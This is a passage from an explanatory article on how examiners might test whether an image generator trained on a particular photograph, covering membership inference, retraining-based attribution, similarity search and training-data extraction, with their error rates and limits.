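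The unused paintings were by the same artists as the used ones, so this comparison is fairer than LAION against COCO. But Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the paintings they were testing. Their main results give accuracy and AUC (the chance that a random used picture scores above a random unused one), but no true positive rate at a low false positive rate. If the LoRA errors were split evenly between used and unused paintings, the test wrongly flagged about 40 of the 200 unused ones. Wu and colleagues also excluded near-duplicates, so the results don't show whether CGI-DM could distinguish Reyes's portrait from the next frame on the same roll.

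Later work has moved towards testing for subjects rather than individual pictures. In *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, Man, Wei and Chen (2026) collect several pictures of a person, building or artwork, then fine-tune copies of the model towards and away from them. If the outputs change a lot, they infer that the model had already learned the subject. Average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86 on four models, including FLUX.1, but again no true positive rate was reported at a low false positive rate.

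A positive result there is weak evidence that any one photograph was used, because the model could have learned Reyes's face from other photographs. The labels are also partly circular. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers checked them by searching the training data and by generating pictures of each subject, so the benchmark may partly reward detecting which subjects the model can draw.

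### Can anyone know the false positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests will not solve the underlying problem. To accuse a company on the strength of a positive result, one has to know how often the test would be positive if the company had left the picture out:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\right]$$

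Here $D_0$ is the training set without the suspect image $x$, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the test score, and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as positive. The probability is taken over the many possible models trained without $x$. Measuring it would require retraining the generator repeatedly, which costs too much even for someone who has the data and the training procedure.

Comparison pictures measure how one model behaves on other pictures, rather than the false positive rate for $x$. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of all models trained without $x$ have a low error on it, while every other unused picture always has a high error. The comparison pictures would then give an estimated false positive rate of zero, when the real rate is 50%.

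Most examiners would accept an approximation if the suspect picture were interchangeable with the comparison pictures. Zhang and colleagues explain why it rarely is:

- **Later pictures.** Pictures made after the model's training are certainly unused, but they differ in subject, fashion and camera.
- **Pictures from just before and after the cutoff date.** These are more alike, but the company may have collected that source years earlier, or added newer data without saying so. The test also can't cover the photographer's older work.
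- **Unpublished alternatives.** A photographer publishes the best frame, so the rejects differ from it. Publication also has effects of its own. Other sites may copy or imitate the portrait, and a model that trained on those pictures may find the original familiar without having trained on it.

The last problem applies directly to CDI, which depends on unpublished pictures, and pooling can make it worse. In the worked example above, a gap of 0.02 gave a p-value of 0.08% with 2,000 pictures in each set. The p-value would be the same if the gap came from better lighting in the published set.

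An experiment on text models supports this worry. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes randomly splitting one author's blog posts into a training set and a comparison set. The pooled test still wrongly indicated that the model had trained on posts it had never used. Blind classifiers could not easily detect the slight difference between the sets, so passing a blind check does not guarantee that a comparison is sound.

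### Replies to the objection

One response is to generate the comparison set. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), who include three of CDI's four authors, concede that trusted unused data are rarely available in real disputes. They use another kind of generator to make a variation of each suspect picture, and pass the originals through the same generator's compression so that both sets have the same artefacts. They then estimate what share of the suspect pictures the company used.

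On the one diffusion model tested, the average error was 22 to 28 percentage points, compared with 7 to 10 with real unused pictures. With an error of 22 to 28 points, an estimate of 35% would be unremarkable even if the company had used only 10% of a collection. The experiment also left out the case in which the company had used none of the pictures, so it does not show how often the method would falsely indicate that a developer had used them.

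Others defend pooling itself. Qi and colleagues separated used from unused sets of only 30 pictures with an AUC above 95%. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) also found that tests on single recordings were unreliable but pooled tests worked. Both results show that a real signal exists when the comparison set is sound. Zhang and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a claimant can't establish that the set is sound.

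The audio study suggests a remedy. Developers could set aside some data before training and disclose which data they held back. If a developer held back a random tenth of each photographer's pictures, that tenth would be a matched comparison set for the rest, except for any pictures with copies elsewhere in the training data. Without such a set, Zhang and colleagues have the stronger argument. A positive result from a well-run pooled test is a good reason to ask a court for the training data, but the stated error rate is only as reliable as the comparison pictures.

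Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is a close copy extracted from the model, which belongs with the search for matches. The others are watermarks and random marks called canaries, which the owner must add before publication. Their example of a canary is hidden text in a news article. For an image, a photographer might choose one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and add it to a picture before posting it. An examiner would later measure the model's error on all 1,000 versions and rank them. If the model never trained on the marked picture, and nothing else in its data depended on the choice of pattern, the published version is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it has one of the ten lowest errors is then at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and the test needs no comparison photographs. An image generator's compression might erase such a faint pattern, so the method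 would need testing on pictures first.

### What a positive result proves

At best, a positive result proves that the company used the suspect picture, or some of the suspect collection, in training. Even that may be too specific for a single picture, because tests often flag unused pictures that closely resemble used ones, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe a company defending itself in court by running the accuser's test on such lookalikes and showing that it wrongly flags them. A positive result for Reyes's portrait could mean only that the company trained on another frame taken that afternoon, or on a cropped copy from a fan site.

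No membership test examines the disputed output, so linking the portrait to that output takes separate evidence.

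## Choosing what would count as a correct attribution

Attribution methods often disagree about which training pictures contributed most to an output. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) compared the pictures that several methods ranked highest for the same outputs. Almost every pair of methods had at most 35% of these pictures in common.

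Attribution scores can be judged only against a stated test, not by looking at the list of training images they produce, and a method can pass one test and fail another. For language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that no method performed best on every task and that results depended on how the task was set up.

### Removing one unit and retraining

The most direct test is leave-one-out: retrain the model without one picture and see what changes. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives the effect of training picture $i$ on an output $x$ as

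$$\Delta_i(x) = V(x;\theta_{D\setminus i}) - V(x;\theta_D)$$

Here $\theta_D$ is the model's weights after training on the full set $D$, and $\theta_{D\setminus i}$ is its weights after retraining without picture $i$. $V$ is the number the examiner chooses to measure, such as the model's denoising error on the disputed picture, or the similarity between that picture and the one the model now makes from the same prompt and seed. Similarity is easier to explain to a court, because the denoising error can shift slightly without any visible change in the picture.

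Scoring a whole training set this way takes one retraining per picture, which would mean 800 million for Lens. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) considered this intractable even for training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 pictures. A photographer who has already named one portrait needs far fewer retrainings, but even one is very expensive for a commercial generator.

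Leave-one-out can also understate an image's influence when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose the set includes Ana Reyes's portrait and two crops of it from fan sites. Removing any one of the three leaves the other two, so each effect may be close to zero, even if removing all three would change the generated face.

A larger unit avoids this problem. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) remove a whole source, such as an artist's portfolio, in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* They train a separate add-on for each source and keep the base model fixed, so discarding one add-on gives exactly the model they would have built without that source. This works only for models built that way from the start. The result also applies to the portfolio as a whole and doesn't identify a particular picture in it.

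### Changes caused by retraining itself

Training starts from random weights and uses the pictures in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. If an examiner retrains without the portrait and gets a slightly different face, the missing portrait may not be the reason, because retraining on the full data might have changed the face just as much.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should compare two groups of models, one trained with the example and one without it. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Comparing only the averages would have missed most of that point's effect.

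For small image models, the variation between training runs can be slight. Georgiev and colleagues trained many models separately on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and the models made nearly indistinguishable pictures from the same generation seed. Versions of Stable Diffusion also made similar pictures from the same seed, but those versions were related checkpoints, so the result doesn't show how much a commercial model would change if its developer retrained it from scratch.

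An examiner therefore has to measure how much the disputed model's pictures vary between training runs. One way is to retrain it 19 times on the full data and once without the portrait, generate a picture from each of the 20 models, and rank the pictures by how far each is from the disputed one. If the portrait made no difference, the picture from the model trained without it would be furthest away only one time in 20. Several runs without the portrait would be better, since a single run can't show whether its result is typical.

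If the removed unit is large, the examiner needs a second comparison, because removing any training data may change the output. If the unit is 500 photographs by one photographer, the examiner should also retrain the model without 500 comparable photographs by other people.

Murata and colleagues define their counterfactual using the same random choices in both runs, which gives one definite answer for one training run. This doesn't solve the problem, because removing data changes the training batches, so the two runs can still diverge. Different random choices might also give a different answer. An examiner who has the company's original training settings should repeat that run without the portrait and report how much the result varies across runs with different random choices.

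### Removing the top-ranked pictures together

Because leave-one-out costs so much, researchers often test an attribution method by removing many of its top-ranked pictures at once. Serrà and colleagues did it like this:

1. They generated 20 pictures and recorded the seeds.
2. For each one, the attribution method picked the 2% of training pictures with the highest scores.
3. They removed all of those pictures, up to 40% of the training set, and retrained from scratch.
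4. They generated the 20 pictures again from the same seeds and compared them with the originals, using four measures of similarity.
5. They did the same with training pictures picked at random.

Six runs of this test covered 120 generated pictures in all. Each method's score is an AUC, which here is the chance that a picture changed more after removing the training images the method chose than another picture did after removing random ones. A method no better than random selection would score 0.5. The best method averaged 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on COCO.

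The test needs the random removals to show how much the pictures change simply because there is less training data. Even with up to 40% of the data removed at random, the retrained models made very similar pictures. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, most of the CIFAR-10 pictures stayed between 0.8 and 1. After the best method's removals, they fell to between 0.4 and 0.9.

Removing 20 lists of pictures together saves computing time, but an output might change because of pictures listed for another output. This was probably a minor problem for most methods, since the lists for two outputs typically shared 2% to 7% of their pictures, compared with 2% by chance. But one method's lists overlapped by 26% to 40%.

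The number of pictures removed varies between studies and affects what a result means. Georgiev and colleagues removed the top 200, 500 or 1,000. Zheng and colleagues removed 1,000 from training sets of 5,000, a fifth of the data.

All these experiments removed the pictures that the method ranked highest. The top 1,000 might belong to 900 photographers. A large change after removing them is evidence that the method found something important, but none of the 900 photographers can use it to show that their own work mattered.

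### The linear datamodelling score

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests whether a method can predict the effects of many different removals. The procedure for one output is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, usually containing half the pictures each.
2. Train a new model on each subset. To reduce the noise from retraining, train several with different random starts.
3. Measure something about the output on each model, usually the denoising error, and average it over the models trained on the same subset.
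4. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the pictures in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measurement, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose a training set has six pictures, A to F, and a method gives them scores of 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. A higher sum of scores predicts a lower denoising error on the disputed output.

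| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured error | Measured rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 1 | 0.032 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 6 | 2 | 0.030 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, F | 5 | 3 | 0.041 | 3 | 0 |
| D, E, F | 1 | 4 | 0.055 | 4 | 0 |

With $n$ subsets and rank differences $d$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

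A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and random scores would average 0. Four subsets are far too few, because random guessing would score 0.8 or higher one time in six. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each, for a total of 500 models per dataset. They could then reuse those models to test any number of methods and outputs, which is a large part of the LDS's appeal.

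The score seems fairly stable. *dattri* (2024) reports that it changed little when the researchers repeated the test with new subsets or new random starts, except for methods that scored close to 0. However, the models were small image classifiers. Scores for diffusion models are often low. The best method in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored 0.16 on pictures generated by a CIFAR-10 model.

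The LDS can be high even when the effects are negligible, because it uses only the order of the measurements. If the four errors in the table were 0.030001, 0.030000, 0.030002 and 0.030003, the LDS would still be 0.8, even though the error would barely depend on which half of the data the model was trained on.

Something like this happens in real models. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) found that with a large enough training set, the probability of generating a given picture was nearly the same whichever half of it they removed. Their method could find influential pictures but was poor at predicting how much removing them would change the output. It often predicted that removing a group of pictures would reduce the error on an output, but removals mostly increased it. They conclude that the method needs more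 work before anyone relies on it where the numbers must be accurate, and give copyright infringement as an example.

Serrà and colleagues reject the LDS and consider retraining without the top-ranked pictures the only reliable test. Developers may also tune a method to the benchmark. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues point out that the developers of one leading method chose its unusual formula because it raised the LDS, and had no theoretical reason for it. A lawyer cross-examining an expert should ask whether the method's settings were chosen using the same data that produced its published score.

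### Passing a group test without identifying one picture

Suppose 2,000 training pictures show piers in the rain, and a generated image of a pier depends only on how many of them the model was trained on. An attribution method gives each of the 2,000 a score of 1 and every other picture a score of 0.

This method would do very well. Removing its 2,000 top-ranked pictures would ruin the pier. Its prediction for any random half of the data would be the number of pier pictures in that half, so its LDS would be a perfect 1. But it gives no reason to choose Reyes's portrait over the other 1,999 pictures, and leaving out only the portrait would probably make no visible difference.

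Real methods rarely produce exact ties. Small errors in the scores would push one of the 2,000 to the top, and a court could easily mistake that picture for the source of the output. The experiments on real models don't rule this out. For each output, Serrà and colleagues removed 1,000 pictures, or 2% of CIFAR-10. A good result supports a claim about those 1,000 as a group, but is only weak evidence about the one ranked first.

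### A benchmark with a known answer

Wang, Efros and colleagues avoided retraining from scratch in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) by building cases in which they knew part of the answer. They fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion on a single photograph of an object, or on a small group of pictures in one style, and then generated new pictures of that object or in that style. Because they had just added those training pictures, called exemplars, they knew that the exemplars had influenced the results. They made more than 18,000 such models and over 4 million pictures.

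The method under test gets one of the generated pictures and has to find the exemplar among a million random pictures from LAION. The main score, Recall@10, is the share of exemplars that appear in the method's top ten. Random guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 tries. Standard image-similarity methods found 19% to 55% of the object exemplars and 17% to 23% of the style exemplars.

These figures measure how well a method finds a picture that someone has deliberately emphasised. There are several reasons to doubt that they carry over to ordinary training:

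- **The exemplar had special treatment.** Fine-tuning concentrated on one picture or a handful, instead of spreading the training over hundreds of millions.
- **The benchmark favours resemblance.** The researchers removed object categories in which the generated pictures didn't match the exemplar well. The wrong answers were random pictures, which are much easier to reject than the next frame from the same afternoon.
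- **The answer is only partly known.** Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original training pictures also influence the results. Adding a photograph of a squash and then generating a squash doesn't show that the model would have made a different one without it.

The researchers also tested whether the methods that did well on the main benchmark did well on models fine-tuned on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated pictures. For sets of up to 100 they tended to, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. At 1,000 pictures the correlation was only 0.10, so a method's rank on the benchmark was almost no help in predicting its rank at that size. Commercial training sets are at least hundreds of thousands of times larger.

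Wang and colleagues also convert similarity scores into percentages. A figure of 25% is the estimated chance that a picture is the exemplar, calibrated on these specially made models. A court could easily misread it as meaning that a quarter of the output came from that picture.

The benchmark is most useful in disputes over fine-tuned models, which resemble the ones it tests. But in those cases an examiner may not need an attribution method. Each of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about six minutes, so someone with the twenty portraits used to train an add-on could retrain it without each one in turn in about two hours, plus the time for repeat runs to measure random variation.

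### Which test fits which claim

The right test depends on what the claimant says was responsible, and for what. On copyright, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues ask whether removing certain copyrighted works would substantially reduce the probability of generating the picture. To answer that, an examiner has to remove the works the claimant owns, whatever their attribution scores.

| Claim | Test that fits | What to compare it with |
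|---|---|---|
| This portrait changed the output | Leave-one-out retraining without the portrait | Repeated retraining on the full data |
| This photographer's work changed the output | Retraining without all of that photographer's pictures | Full-data runs, and runs without as many similar pictures by others |
| Photographs of Reyes supplied the face | Retraining without every picture of her, then comparing faces | Full-data runs, and runs without as many pictures of someone else |
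| A portrait used in fine-tuning changed the output | Repeating the fine-tuning without that portrait | Repeated fine-tuning on all the portraits |
| A method can rank contributors, for example to divide royalties | LDS, with each contributor's pictures kept or removed together | Random scores, and the actual size of the changes |

In the third row, the examiner should compare only the faces, because the coat and the pier may account for most of the similarity score for the whole picture.

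For the first four claims, an attribution method can help choose which pictures to remove, but its ranking can't replace the retraining. If retraining is impossible, the expert has to rely on an estimate, and should be able to show how well the same method predicted the effects of actually removing the same kind of unit on a similar model. A good LDS for random halves of CIFAR-10 is poor support for a claim about one portrait in a training set of a billion images.

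The two sides should agree on the unit, the measure and the size of change that counts before anyone runs the test. Otherwise each expert can try several combinations and report the one that suits their client.

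## Searching for matching images and copies

An examiner who has the training images usually searches them for pictures that resemble the disputed output before paying for any retraining. The search may find pictures nobody had thought of, such as a fan site's crop of Ana Reyes's portrait. Most results show only resemblance, but a near-identical match can be strong evidence that the model trained on some copy of the picture.

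### How a search works

1. A program computes an embedding of every training picture. SSCD, an embedding model built to detect copies, gives each picture 512 numbers, so the embeddings of a billion pictures take up about 2 terabytes before compression.
2. The same program computes an embedding of the output.
3. It scores every training picture by its similarity to the output and sorts the results.
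4. The examiner keeps either the top results or everything above a chosen score.
5. A slower program compares the details of the pictures on this shortlist, and then a person looks at what remains.

The usual score is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The program multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds the products and divides the sum by both vector lengths. For the short embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which both have vector length 1, the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The maximum is 1, and unrelated pictures usually score much lower.

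To save time, large search systems often group the embeddings into clusters and search only the most promising ones, so they can miss a match. An examiner who reports no match should say whether the program compared the output with every picture.

The detailed comparison in step 5 rejects many candidate matches. Szilvasy, Mazaré and Douze (2024), in *Vector search with small radiuses*, used SSCD to compare 100,000 Flickr pictures with 10 million others. A second program then looked for distinctive points that lined up in both pictures of a pair. The researchers had to check about a million pairs to find 100,000 that passed the looser of two standards.

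### What each measure catches and misses

Pixel distance compares two pictures point by point, so it works well when a copy lines up with the original. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, got Stable Diffusion to reproduce a photograph of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz at a distance of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. But pixel distance can miss a copy that the model has shifted or cropped, and it makes different plain pictures look like matches. On small pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all pairs closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes.

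Embeddings handle such changes better, but which images count as similar depends on the embedding model. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla et al., 2022) tested ten embedding models on ten search tasks. The table shows results on four of the tasks for three of the models: SSCD, CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and DINO (trained on pictures without labels). A score of 100 means every correct match ranked above every wrong one.

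| What the search had to find | SSCD | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Paris landmark in another photograph | 46 | 69 | 45 |
| An object or background cut out, altered and pasted into another photograph | 67 | 20 | 46 |
| A square patch pasted into another picture | 90 | 60 | 94 |
| Half of a picture, with the other half redrawn by a diffusion model | 100 | 48 | 99 |

CLIP was the best of the three at recognising a landmark and the worst at finding copied material. A high CLIP score may therefore mean only that two pictures show the same kind of thing. DINO did well on pasted patches partly because the researchers compared the embeddings area by area and kept the highest score; a single score for a whole picture can hide a copied part. But it was weaker than SSCD when the copied object had been resized, flipped or blurred.

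SSCD also produces false matches. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset of 104 million captioned pictures, used SSCD to remove duplicates. SSCD caught crops, colour changes and added watermarks that a simpler fingerprint of light and dark areas had missed, but it also gave a similarity score of 0.92 to two bar charts with the same design and completely different data.

An examiner could use SSCD to look for copies of Reyes's portrait, and CLIP to collect other pictures of women in raincoats on piers. If several of those pictures resemble the output as closely as the portrait does, the portrait's similarity score is weak evidence.

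### Thresholds and chance matches

Somepalli and colleagues treat an SSCD score of 0.5 as a sign of possible copying, others require 0.7, and *MONET*'s developers removed pictures that scored above 0.75. The score doesn't measure the percentage of an image that was copied or the probability that copying occurred.

At the 0.75 threshold, SSCD has a reported precision of 90% on a test called DISC2021, meaning that nine in ten flagged pairs are real copies. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) describes the test as having 50,000 query pictures, of which 10,000 are true copies, and 1 million reference pictures. If SSCD finds half of the copies at this threshold, it would also flag about 560 wrong pairs among 50 billion comparisons, or roughly one in 90 million.

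An error rate that low sounds negligible, but a search of a commercial training set makes an enormous number of comparisons. At one chance match per 100 million comparisons, a search of a billion pictures should produce

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

chance matches on average. If the matches occur independently, the probability of at least one is $1-e^{-10}$, or more than 99.99%. To keep that probability below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 100 billion.

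If the photographer brings a single portrait and the examiner compares only that with the output, the same score is much stronger evidence, because the examiner makes one comparison instead of a billion. This advantage disappears if the photographer first found the output by searching through millions of generated pictures. The error rate also varies with the subject, since two photographs of women in yellow raincoats are far more likely to score highly than two pictures chosen at random.

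One remedy is to check whether the best match is unusually close for that output. For their CIFAR-10 models, Carlini and colleagues divided the output's distance to each training picture by its average distance to the 50 nearest training pictures (and by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking). Suppose a generated sky is 0.060 from its closest match and 0.065 from the nearest 50 on average. The ratio is 0.92, so the closest match is not unusually close. A generated car that is 0.07 from its closest match and averages 0.20 from the nearest 50 has a ratio of 0.35, which suggests a copy even though the raw distance is larger.

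Another approach is to set the threshold using searches of the full training set. *LCMem* (2025), which concerns a different copy detector, does this for a collection of celebrity photographs. For each of 2,000 validation photographs, the researchers searched the whole training set and recorded the best score. They set the threshold so that only 5% of these best scores exceeded it. A threshold based on random pairs would be too low, because the best of many scores is nearly always higher than a typical one.

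The prompt can also create a misleading match, because a picture generated from a training image's caption will tend to resemble that image more than a random one. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, generated pictures from the captions of 2,365 training images that Stable Diffusion had not memorised, then tested whether each picture was closer to its caption's own image than to random images. This test wrongly identified 596 of the training images as memorised.

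Their better test compares like with like. For a suspect image, the examiner generates several pictures from its caption and takes their median similarity $s$ to the image. The examiner does the same for $N$ control images that the model has not memorised, each with its own caption. If $k$ of the controls score at least as high as $s$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{N+1}$$

If none of 300 controls scores as high, $p$ is 1/301, or about 0.3%. For Reyes's portrait, the controls should be other photographs of people outdoors with similarly detailed captions.

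### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Three early studies searched for copies on a large scale. The third, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), used prompts from real users.

| Study | Model | Source of the prompts | Pictures generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli, 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Random training captions | 9,000 | About 170 scored above 0.5 against 12 million training images |
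| Carlini, 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | 175 million | 107 training images copied almost exactly |
| Somepalli, 2023 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Real users | 100,000 | About 1,200 scored above 0.5 against 400 million training images |

The results cannot be compared as rates. Both studies by Somepalli and colleagues counted outputs that scored above a similarity threshold, which can include partial copies and false alarms from simple textures. They also searched only part of the training data, so they must have missed some copies. Carlini and colleagues counted training images that the model had reproduced almost whole, but they chose the prompts most likely to produce copies. Even so, only about one prompt in 3,300 yielded a confirmed copy.

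Carlini and colleagues found most of their candidates without looking at the training images. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, using different random noise each time. An ordinary prompt should give varied results, so they looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures. To keep plain backgrounds from creating false groups, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and required every tile to match. They then compared the candidates with the training images, confirming 94 copies by pixel distance and 13 more by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye.

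A photographer can use the first part of this method on a model whose training set is secret. If the prompt behind the disputed picture produces nearly the same woman, coat and pier across different seeds, the model has probably memorised something. The photographer can then compare the recurring picture with the portrait.

Duplicates in the training set make copying more likely. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, although this partly reflects how they chose the prompts. In the 2022 study, training images that matched an output with a similarity score above 0.5 had 34 copies on average in the searched set, compared with 12 for a random image. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a model can memorise duplicated images while making new pictures from the rest of its data. A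 low overall rate of copying is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't copied a portrait that appears on hundreds of websites.

Copying depends on captions as well as duplication. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied heavily duplicated images mainly when the duplicates also had similar captions. In models they fine-tuned themselves, giving each duplicate a different caption substantially reduced copying. A distinctive caption can lead a model to reproduce one particular training image.

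A model can also memorise an image that appears only once. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, none of which had duplicates. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training images when tested with the same method. Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images that the researchers tried, a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's.

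### Copying in later models

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, and it studies only template copying in Stable Diffusion 2. In template copying, the model reproduces a layout shared by many training images, such as a product photograph in which only the pattern changes.

The trend depends on how researchers measure copying. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety benchmark, found that Stable Diffusion 2 memorised more than any other model it tested. It also found that models reproduced concepts more strongly than pixels, so its ranking is consistent with a fall in exact copies.

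Majhi and Bagchi measured both kinds. They took 61 images that an earlier benchmark had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generated 1,826 pictures from prompts known to trigger them. Only 39 outputs, or 2.1%, were pixel-level copies, and these came from five images. The test with matched controls still confirmed memorisation of 36 of the 61 images, at an expected false discovery rate of 5%. When they used each image's highest similarity instead of its median, the number rose to about 46, because some images appear only in occasional outputs. An examiner who generates only a few pictures could easily miss such an image.

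On Stable Diffusion 2, comparing each output with the image paired with its caption confirmed no memorised images, yet 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied some image in the candidate set. The model had learned templates, so searching for one particular source was the wrong test. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a similar example from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which six different prompts from one flooring company's product listings produced nearly identical sets of pictures. A match in such a case points to the company's listings as a group, and the highest-scoring listing may rank first only by chance.

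Even these recent studies mostly examine Stable Diffusion models from 2022, whose training data is searchable. The studies' counts of copied images are a poor guide to how often FLUX or a closed commercial generator copies its training images.

### Extracting pictures from fine-tuned models

Extraction is more promising when someone has fine-tuned a model on a few pictures. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, describe a method called FineXtract that needs the fine-tuned model and its base model, but not the training pictures. At each generation step it exaggerates the difference between the two models' noise predictions:

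$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the base model, $\theta'$ is the fine-tuned model, and $w$ sets how strongly the method pushes the output towards whatever the fine-tuning added. For example, if $w$ is 3 and the base and fine-tuned models predict 0.5 and 0.6 for a pixel's noise, the method uses 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The full method makes a similar adjustment for the caption.

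FineXtract generates 50 pictures for every training picture, groups the similar ones and keeps the most central picture in each group. The table shows the share of training pictures it recovered at two SSCD thresholds.

| Training pictures | Fine-tuning method | Recovered above 0.7 | Recovered above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 photographs of an object | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| 4 to 6 photographs of an object | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
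| 10 paintings by an artist | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
| 10 paintings by an artist | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| Those behind public models on Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Those behind public models on Hugging Face | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

According to the paper's summary, the method recovers about 20% of the training pictures in most cases, which fits the looser threshold better than the strict one. It recovered far fewer from LoRA add-ons, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the portrait was not used. The experiments also assumed that the examiner had the training captions and knew how many pictures to look for. Results got worse with more training pictures.

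A successful extraction can be strong evidence because the method does not use Reyes's portrait as an input, and an examiner who finds a near-identical copy among twenty generated pictures has made only twenty comparisons. It still leaves open which model learned the portrait. Majhi and Bagchi found 30 memorised images in RealisticVision, a community model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 29 were also among the 36 confirmed in version 1.4, so the fine-tuned model may have inherited them. An examiner should therefore try to extract the portrait from the base model too.

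Whoever fine-tunes a model can also make copying more likely. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers made LoRA add-ons memorise chosen images by repeating them during training. They warn that someone could do this deliberately and then share the add-on. The training settings may show how often the portrait was repeated.

### Comparing patches instead of whole pictures

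A generated picture may combine a coat from one photograph with water from another. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score training images by comparing small patches. The method is "nonparametric" in that it needs only the output and the training images, not the model's weights.

The method adds noise to the output, divides it into overlapping patches and compares each one with the patches in every training image. It turns the distances into weights:

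$$W_i=\frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the output's patch to training patch $i$, after scaling for the noise level, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $d_i^2/2\sigma^2$ is 1, 2 and 5 for three training patches, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. For each patch of the output, the method adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image. It then sums these totals across the output and averages over five noise levels. The formula comes from a mathematical account of how an ideal model restricted to local patches would remove noise.

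Zhao and colleagues tested the method with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of retraining on random subsets of the training data. The comparison includes D-TRAK, a leading method that does use the model's weights.

| Training set | CLIP | Patch method | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
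| All of CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The patch method was much better than CLIP, though all the scores were low. In a second test, the researchers removed the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures for each of 60 outputs and retrained the model. On faces, the median pixel distance between the old and new outputs was 14.4 for the patch method, 13.2 for D-TRAK and 10.3 for CLIP. These results again apply to groups of 1,000 pictures, not single ones.

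The method gives the same scores for every model trained on the same images, even if one model memorised the portrait and another barely learned from it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their approach as closer to perceived similarity than to causation. The weights for each patch always add up to 100%, so the method credits some training images for a patch of grey water even if thousands would have served equally well. All the experiments used pictures 32 or 64 pixels wide. In a dispute, the method may be most useful for showing an examiner which parts of two pictures to compare.

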